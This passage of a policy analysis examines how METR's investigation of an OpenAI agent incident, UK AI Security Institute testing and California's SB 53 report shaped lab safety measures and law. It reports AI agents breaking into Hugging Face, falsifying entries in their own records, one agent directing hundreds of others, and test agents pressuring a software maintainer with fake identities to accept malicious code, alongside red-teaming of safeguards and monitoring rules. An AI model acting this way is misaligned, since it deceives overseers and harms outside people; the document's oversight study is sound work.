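METR sent OpenAI the first draft of its findings on 1 August, long before the public saw them, and revised versions on 2, 7, 13, 19 and 21 August. The private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had METR paraphrase others. OpenAI says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis" but does not identify which findings it used.

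In one case, a draft visibly changed OpenAI's decision about what data to provide. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to use the existing data because collecting more would take a long time. In its 7 August draft, METR warned that its roughly 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at about 30%. On 12 August it invited the investigators back to study a more complete set.

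This is good evidence that OpenAI acted on the research, because it had chosen not to collect the data and changed course after receiving a finding against that choice. But the decision was about how to investigate and did not itself make any model safer. OpenAI might also have needed the same transcripts later for its own report.

Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators learned from the extra data, only on their second-to-last day, how much effort agents had put into manipulating their own records. Agents had deliberately put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but they raised the possibility of more serious tampering that nobody had detected. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would probably have missed this.

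The drafts may also have changed how OpenAI understood the agents' motives. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's account of 26 August also includes this explanation, but still describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident.

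This could be conceptual use, but the evidence is weaker than for the transcripts. OpenAI's researchers were studying the same events at the same time, and METR says the company's understanding developed alongside its own. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not compare the two accounts and point out what had changed.

### The new safety measures

OpenAI made much larger changes to how it trained and tested models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause in training. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

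Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 26 August OpenAI said it would also specify which teams must respond to such incidents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

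The dates show how much of METR's work OpenAI had when it took each step.

| Change at OpenAI | Date | What OpenAI had from METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the hacking tests and tightened controls on research systems | From 19 July | Nothing; the investigation had not begun |
| Paused training for two weeks | Announced 18 August, apparently after it had ended | Probably the first two drafts at most |
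| Made monitoring compulsory | Announced 18 August | Up to four drafts |
| Promised clearer rules on who can stop and restart a run | 26 August | All the drafts |

METR can take little credit for the pause. OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause had probably begun by about 4 August. By then METR had submitted only two drafts, and in the first it said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. OpenAI also gave another reason for slowing down. It had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its frontier safety policy.

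The case for crediting METR with the monitoring rules is slightly better, since METR had examined how well companies monitored their agents in its May report. But OpenAI had studied the monitoring of written reasoning for years. It had also said on 21 July, before METR's investigation began, that the incident showed a need for better monitoring during internal tests. The investigation did not cover safeguards.

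OpenAI had its own strong argument for more monitoring. It calculated that its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the attack. Fortune also pointed out that written reasoning can mislead, though Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make this less likely.

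The rules on stopping a run respond directly to the failures of May, June and early July. METR had no authority to investigate those failures, and OpenAI described them itself. New training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents is a less prominent change, but it matches METR's findings most closely. METR had documented how one agent directed hundreds of others, and its drafts may have helped OpenAI see the problem, though OpenAI does not say so.

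OpenAI would probably have taken most of these measures without METR. The attack had harmed another company, embarrassed OpenAI, and exposed specific weaknesses that OpenAI could fix. This gave managers reasons to accept costs and delays they had not accepted after METR's warning in May. Publishing both reports on the same day, 26 August, made METR's influence harder to judge, because outsiders never saw how OpenAI would have explained the incident without METR's findings, or how it would have responded to them once they were public.

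### Effects outside OpenAI

Other labs were also reconsidering their practices that summer. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking about how to scale AI safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The article appeared on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR published its findings, so the published report can't have caused the shift.

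METR's report gave outsiders a second account of the incident, with details that OpenAI's first announcement had lacked. It also changed the views of at least one expert, Cotra, who writes that she had been badly wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated and what their goals were. She also had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She now thinks that leading models will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. This is her personal view, not METR's. Her change of mind is an example of conceptual use, but she is one of the researchers and does not have the authority to change a lab's safeguards.

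### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued against calling the investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could veto any question. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms, and could refuse to invite METR back after the next incident. An air crash investigator with legal powers does not depend on the airline's goodwill in this way.

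METR's account supports part of this criticism. The investigators write that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes it.

In OpenAI's defence, it voluntarily let the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way. It invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete, and gave them the transcripts behind one of their most worrying findings. OpenAI also disclosed embarrassing facts outside METR's scope, including the late-May observation and the advice on 27 June not to stop the test. A company interested only in protecting its reputation would probably have left these out.

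This defence is convincing about the data but much less so about the scope. The extra visits helped METR answer its seven questions more fully, but OpenAI did not let it ask why staff had failed to pass on what they saw or whether the new rules would prevent a repeat. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how its staff and managers handled the warnings.

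## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without the power to decide

METR is a private organisation and could not make OpenAI widen its investigation. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government, but it too needs a lab's agreement to test a model before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in November 2023, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

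The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised research that would inform British and international policy and provide technical tools for regulation. But the institute is not a regulator and can't block a model's launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this.

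The institute's findings therefore have an effect only if they persuade someone else. The labs decide what to do about their models, and ministers and Parliament decide what the law should require. According to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with labs is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure.

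### From a finding to a fix

The most detailed account of this work is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In May 2025 the institute began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm.

OpenAI gave the testers far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past safeguards for many different harmful requests. When they found a weakness, they reported it to OpenAI, which assessed the report, strengthened the safeguards and let the institute try again. The teams met about once a week, from before OpenAI released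 ChatGPT Agent in July until it released GPT-5 in August.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to better enforcement of the company's rules, and some to further training of the filters. OpenAI does not say how many of the reported flaws it fixed.

According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system. Developing these methods also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. The repeated rounds of testing let the institute check OpenAI's fixes, whereas Apollo never tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.

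Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with the institute and its US counterpart. Both bodies tested several versions of the filters Anthropic used with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic improved the filters in response. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to deal with a whole class of similar attacks, rather than block only the method the testers had used.

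Some of these repairs came after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic also says that government testers found flaws in its safeguards before and after deployment. Computer Weekly quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used, which is true of only some of these flaws.

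### How much the fixes owe to the institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before deployment, citing the science department's annual report for 2025–26. That count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the labs repaired, and the department has an interest in showing that its spending produces results.

The labs' accounts are better evidence of uptake because they link particular findings to particular repairs. However, they are not neutral, since they made the labs look cooperative and the institute look useful. OpenAI and Anthropic published them on the same day, and the institute welcomed them in a post of its own. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits the testing with concrete security improvements, but it relies on the same two accounts and is not independent confirmation.

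Other testers might also have found some of the flaws. OpenAI says it put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. The institute found some weaknesses only because it had inside information, and OpenAI thinks attackers would have had much more trouble finding them. That makes it less likely that anyone else would have reported or exploited them.

Even so, this is probably instrumental use. The labs admit to specific failures in their products, which they could have left out of a purely promotional account. Anthropic's redesign is the most convincing example, because the company did more than was needed to close the gap the testers had shown it.

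The arrangement also suited the labs because their engineers were already building and improving filters and could use reports of flaws to decide what to repair next. OpenAI did not tie the institute's work to a single launch, so a finding that arrived a week late was still useful for the next version. Neither company mentions delaying or cancelling a launch because of a government finding. The institute thus had its clearest effect on decisions that engineers could make with modest effort. Similarly, OpenAI's reviewers improved the tests of its open-weight model but had no say in its release.

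### Losing access in September 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), relaying a Financial Times story in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic made the model available only to a group of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including some abroad. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week.

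The US government had already restricted Anthropic's models that year. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive. Access was later restored, and by late July the institute was testing Mythos 5.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official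 told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind, and The Straits Times carried a Reuters story on the news, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and by then the institute had already gone about three weeks without Mythos 5.1.

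It is unclear who decided to withhold that model. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, and the company's announcement also suggests that it was waiting for the US government. The US official said reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, US agencies may have cleared GPT-6 Astra before the institute tested it. Anthropic may therefore have been as willing as ever to work with the institute. Voluntary testing depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the labs, so the institute could lose access even if it had excellent relations with every lab.

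A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. For models on general sale, a legal duty would have given the companies a reason to resist the White House, or at least forced the two governments to settle the matter between themselves. But a company facing conflicting demands might have kept its model out of Britain.

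### When the institute's own tests went wrong

The institute has had a serious failure of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one by having seven models try to hack into both. The 122 runs had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project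 and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute disclosed the incident in August, and Stokel-Walker covered it on 7 August in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to limit internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, says it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The institute resumed most of its testing that week, about nine weeks after the incident.

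The institute could act quickly because the staff who discovered the problem could stop the tests themselves, without asking a company for data or persuading it that the danger was real. But during the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute had suspended the kind of test that could reveal the most about such a model.

But the institute already controlled the same decision before the incident, when it also had reasons to be careful. According to the list of publications on its blog, the AI Security Institute reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the same day. The first action against outsiders in the institute's tests did not occur until four days later.

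Four days is a short time to redesign a test, and cheating is much less alarming than an attack on strangers, but the institute's staff must have known about the cheating for some time before they published a report on it. The institute concedes it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. OpenAI had likewise continued its hacking tests after its own staff saw warning signs. At both organisations, authority over the tests made a quick response possible, but an actual incident seems to have prompted it.

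### The December cyber results

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. Both models broke into the network without help in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, safeguards were off and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity.

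The order of events suggests that the institute's report confirmed OpenAI's rating rather than influenced it. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had early evidence that Astra might reach this level. As Jones reported, it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" when it released the model in early September. It gave GPT-6.2 the same rating in a system card published on 17 November, two weeks before the institute's report.

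There is no public evidence that the institute's results made OpenAI more confident in its rating of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's own evidence had already supported that rating in August. The results might still have had that effect, because the institute tested the model around the time of its release and could have shared them with OpenAI privately.

Confirming a lab's claim doesn't count as uptake, but it is still useful. A lab that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so outsiders have some reason to want a second opinion. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the IT security firm fromIT, reports that the NCSC responded to the result by warning organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC wanted organisations to act faster, but none of its advice was new and nobody was obliged to follow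 it.

Earlier, on 28 September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI had released the model more than three weeks before, so the published finding came too late to affect the launch. Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, partly because that model was too willing to exceed its instructions. The two findings are similar, and the institute may have told OpenAI about its results in advance. But they concern different models, and OpenAI did not mention the institute when it explained its decision.

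### The effect on British law

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would turn the labs' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. Two years later the agreements were still voluntary, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

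The government began to pay more attention to AI security in autumn 2026. On 22 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with suitable transparency. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reported on 11 October that ministers were preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation. The next day the government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) says they include "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents. These sound much more modest than the law Labour had promised.

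The institute was one of the bodies that issued this announcement, so its evidence may well have helped shape the plans. Its own proposals were voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), also published on 12 October, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to work with the labs on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Such standards would bind companies only if a law or contract required it.

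This caution is reasonable because it is ministers' job to decide what the law should require, and methods of testing AI change so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. But the institute also needs the labs' consent to do its work, which gives it a reason not to demand rules they would dislike. Legal powers of access would remove that reason, though they might also make companies less willing to volunteer the inside information that made the 2025 tests so productive.

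The most restrictive proposal before Parliament came from a campaign group, ControlAI. According to Jones, its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it illegal to develop superintelligence in Britain and require ministers to track and limit technology that might lead to it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present it on 8 September as a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's support.

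There is no publicly documented case of a finding by the institute becoming a binding rule in Britain. The institute has had more success with the technical tools that its founding paper promised. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, its free software for testing models.

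## California: from a commissioned report to a law

Britain has not yet passed its promised law on the most powerful AI models, but California has had one since September 2025. The governor who signed it had asked for a report on the subject a year earlier. That report's influence is easier to trace than most, because California publishes each version of a bill, with dated votes and staff analyses of each round of changes.

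### The veto and the request for advice

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm and created a state board to oversee the rules. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm.

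Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss dangerous small models while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of large ones. He wrote that a law for California alone might be justified, but "it must be based on empirical evidence and science."

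When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August, so Wiener had some reason to expect a report hostile to his plans.

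### SB 53 before and after the report

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the experts had published anything. At first it only declared an intention to legislate on the most capable models, possibly using the group's findings. In February he replaced that text with two proposals, which appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). One was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and the other was legal protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. Both came from SB 1047.

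| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the expert group |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a statement of intent |
| 27 February | He adds CalCompute and whistleblower protection |
| 18 March | The group publishes its draft report |
| 27 March | Wiener amends the bill, which still covers only those two subjects |
| 28 May | The Senate passes it 37–0 |
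| 17 June | The group publishes its final report |
| 8 July | Wiener's amendments turn the bill into a law on published safety policies and incident reporting |
| 16 July | The Assembly's privacy committee approves it with further changes, including audits from 2030 |
| 2 and 5 September | The Assembly makes the last amendments; the audits are gone |
| 12 and 13 September | The Assembly passes the bill 59–7, and the Senate accepts the changes 29–8 |
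| 29 September | Newsom signs it, exactly a year after the veto |

The dates and votes come mainly from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which records each action on the bill. No senator voted against SB 53 in May, when it dealt with computers for researchers and protection for employees, but eight voted against it in September, after amendments had made it a bill about how labs manage catastrophic risk.

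### What the experts recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies should tell the public how they manage risk and others should be able to check. It did not support or oppose any bill. It drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew far more than governments or the public about the harm their products did. It also cited an index in which leading AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about their measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

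The group received more than 60 submissions after publishing the draft. The final version was more critical of using computing power alone to decide which companies a law should cover. It also contained new evidence of danger, including Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Within weeks, research Anthropic had done for its own release decision had become evidence for a state's policy.

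The table compares the main recommendations with the law. The middle column describes SB 53 as it stood in March 2025, when the draft report appeared.

| Recommendation | SB 53 in March 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish how they manage serious risks and protect model weights | Absent | Large developers must publish a safety policy and follow it | Adopted |
| Developers publish test results and the terms on which outsiders tested | Absent | Summaries of results, and the extent of outside involvement | Weakened |
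| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Absent | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
| Strong whistleblower protection, perhaps including contractors | Present, and covering contractors | Only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents | Already in the bill, then weakened |
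| Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers | Absent | No required audits and no such protection | Left out |
| Thresholds that match the law's aim and do not rely on computing power alone | $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Weakened |
| A way to update the thresholds | Absent | A state department advises the Legislature every year | Weakened |
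| Openness about training data and how people use the models | Absent | Absent, though a separate 2024 law covers training data | Left out |

The law centres on a published safety policy, which must describe how a company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then and how it responds to incidents. If the company changes the policy materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. This law would still allow that change, but Anthropic would have to explain why it made it.

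Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This rule also strengthens whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a lab could ignore its safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Under SB 53, ignoring the policy is a violation that covered employees may report.

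### What the Legislature removed

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the July hearing, describes a considerably stronger bill than the one Newsom signed. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the cuts and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

Independent auditing was the most important recommendation to be lost. The July analysis noted that the bill still didn't require audits, as the experts had advised and as the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, did. Wiener agreed to annual audits of whether companies followed their own policies, starting in 2030 to give an inexperienced auditing industry time to grow. By 5 September the bill no longer included the requirement.

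Two smaller cuts directly affect evaluators such as METR. The July bill closely followed the report in requiring a lab to publish how much access outside testers had before release, whether they were independent, and how the lab had restricted their work or their freedom to discuss it. The final law requires labs to disclose only the extent of the testers' involvement. The July bill also barred labs from using contracts to stop outside assessors from reporting catastrophic risks to the attorney general, but the Legislature removed that protection along with the others for contractors. An evaluator who works under a nondisclosure agreement, as METR did at OpenAI, therefore gains little from the law.

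The Legislature also dropped a requirement in the July version of the bill that labs publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Labs instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which keeps them confidential.

The report's influence on the threshold for coverage is harder to judge. The experts warned against relying on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but they accepted that a revenue limit could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups. In July the committee's staff cited their criticism of computing power as a threshold as a reason to add a revenue limit of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently proposed. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a summary prepared for the Assembly, shows that the limit had risen to $500 million by 2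 September. The report supported adding a second test but gave little support for one based on revenue.

### Whether the report caused the law

The best evidence that the report influenced the law is a small requirement added in July, because it can be traced to a particular passage and the earlier version of the bill is on record. Under Wiener's bill of 8 July, labs would have had to describe their testing procedures, but not state which results would count as dangerous. The committee's staff noticed that the report quoted Google and OpenAI describing their models' abilities in terms of such thresholds. They proposed requiring labs to disclose these thresholds, Wiener agreed, and the requirement is in the final law.

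Wiener's existing plans are a serious rival explanation for the law as a whole. SB 1047 already provided for incident reporting, audits, whistleblower protection and safety protocols that the public could read in redacted form. On the day of the veto, the bill's backers promised to keep working on AI safety legislation (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Even the state's Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the veto, expected work on new standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024). Some new bill was almost certain, and the report gave Wiener few new ideas.

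But in February Wiener brought back only the least controversial parts of SB 1047. Three weeks after the final report, he restored safety policies and incident reporting as duties to disclose, without the earlier ban on unreasonably risky releases. The report probably explains much of this choice. A vote in Congress may also have affected the timing. On 1 July 2025, a week before Wiener expanded his bill, the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That vote made a state law more worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why the new provisions followed the report so closely.

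Wiener's need for a bill that Newsom would sign is surely also part of the explanation, but the report helped him meet that need. In his veto message, Newsom said much more about what was wrong with SB 1047 than about what should replace it, so the message was a poor guide to what he would accept. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the limit of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties. If the objection to size had been decisive, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. The report's recommendations were a better guide because they came from experts Newsom had chosen, which also made a second veto harder to defend.

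The governor's office also influenced the text directly. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Outsiders can't separate the effect of that collaboration from that of the report.

Industry pressure explains the cuts much better than the additions. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, which called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the paperwork impractical. Several later changes narrowed definitions and simplified disclosures. Anthropic supported the bill, and the law mostly requires what leading labs had already promised to do. The bill's sponsors wrote that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies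 are already voluntarily doing." That made the law easier to pass, but the report may therefore have influenced the statute more than the labs' behavior.

Without the report, California would probably still have had another bill, and perhaps eventually a law. It's much less likely that the law would have taken this form, or that Newsom would have signed it in September 2025.

### From tactical to instrumental use

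The veto looks like tactical use of research. When Newsom rejected SB 1047, he pointed to research still under way, including federal guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. He also asked for another report, which let him reject the bill without appearing indifferent to the danger. Because of the request, supporters lost a year and most of the bill's strongest provisions.

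Newsom's later conduct is evidence that he didn't only want to delay. The experts published a draft within six months, and he signed a law that drew on their work. If delay had been his only aim, he could have set a later deadline or vetoed SB 53. But he may have changed his mind, or found the lighter bill politically easier to sign. A commission can both postpone a decision and inform it, and it is unclear from the record how much each motive mattered to him.

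Newsom commissioned the report, but Wiener and the committee's staff did the most with it. They turned it into legal text, which is instrumental use. When the governor's office announced that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report, it was partly describing that work and partly using the experts to legitimise Newsom's decision. The three experts were more measured, saying in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. That wording is accurate, since the law left out much of their advice on verification.

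### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider argument about how much a government should know before it regulates AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set the standard of proof too high. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies have similar reasons to do so. Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first rules on AI to help people find and study its risks.

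Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, argue in *Science* (2025) that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that policy would ideally draw on both rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. Rigorous evidence comes from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus is general agreement among experts, built on such evidence over time. Bommasani admits that both often emerge slowly. He proposes pursuing them more aggressively, for example by having NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise the search for consensus as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science.

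The two sides agree on a good deal. The California report also used the tobacco and oil industries as warnings, and it counted simulations, adversarial tests and sound theory as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. The report noted that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Both sides can support published safety policies and incident reports, because these produce information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

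They disagree more about how to handle a serious risk while the evidence is incomplete. The case for waiting is that early rules may be useless or harmful and can be hard to undo, whereas disclosure is a fairly small burden and improves later rules. The case against waiting is that some dangers may come with little warning. If a model's abilities jump suddenly, the first convincing evidence of danger could be a disaster. The California experts acknowledged this dilemma, which they took from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by 96 experts.

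SB 1047 would have required developers to limit such risks in advance. SB 53 mainly makes them explain what they are doing, which is a defensible first step if better information leads to better rules. But the law doesn't specify what evidence would justify stricter rules. The California Department of Technology must review new evidence every year, but it makes recommendations only about the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. METR found a similar gap in OpenAI's criteria for dangerous models. Unless someone decides in advance what evidence would be enough, companies can always ask for another study, as Casper and his co-authors fear.

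### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Since then, large developers have had to publish safety policies, and a system card can serve as the report the law requires with each new model. The law's incident reporting system is much harder to assess from outside, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and OES doesn't have to publish its first summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will be anonymous and combine all the cases, so it may not reveal which companies reported anything.

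It isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill also included damage to property, which would have made it easier to argue that an attack on another company's systems was covered. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, and METR found that agents had put false entries in their own records. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could reasonably have disputed that it did. The experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports wouldn't bury the important ones. They also wanted the system to reveal unexpected dangers,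 and a definition this narrow could exclude many of them.

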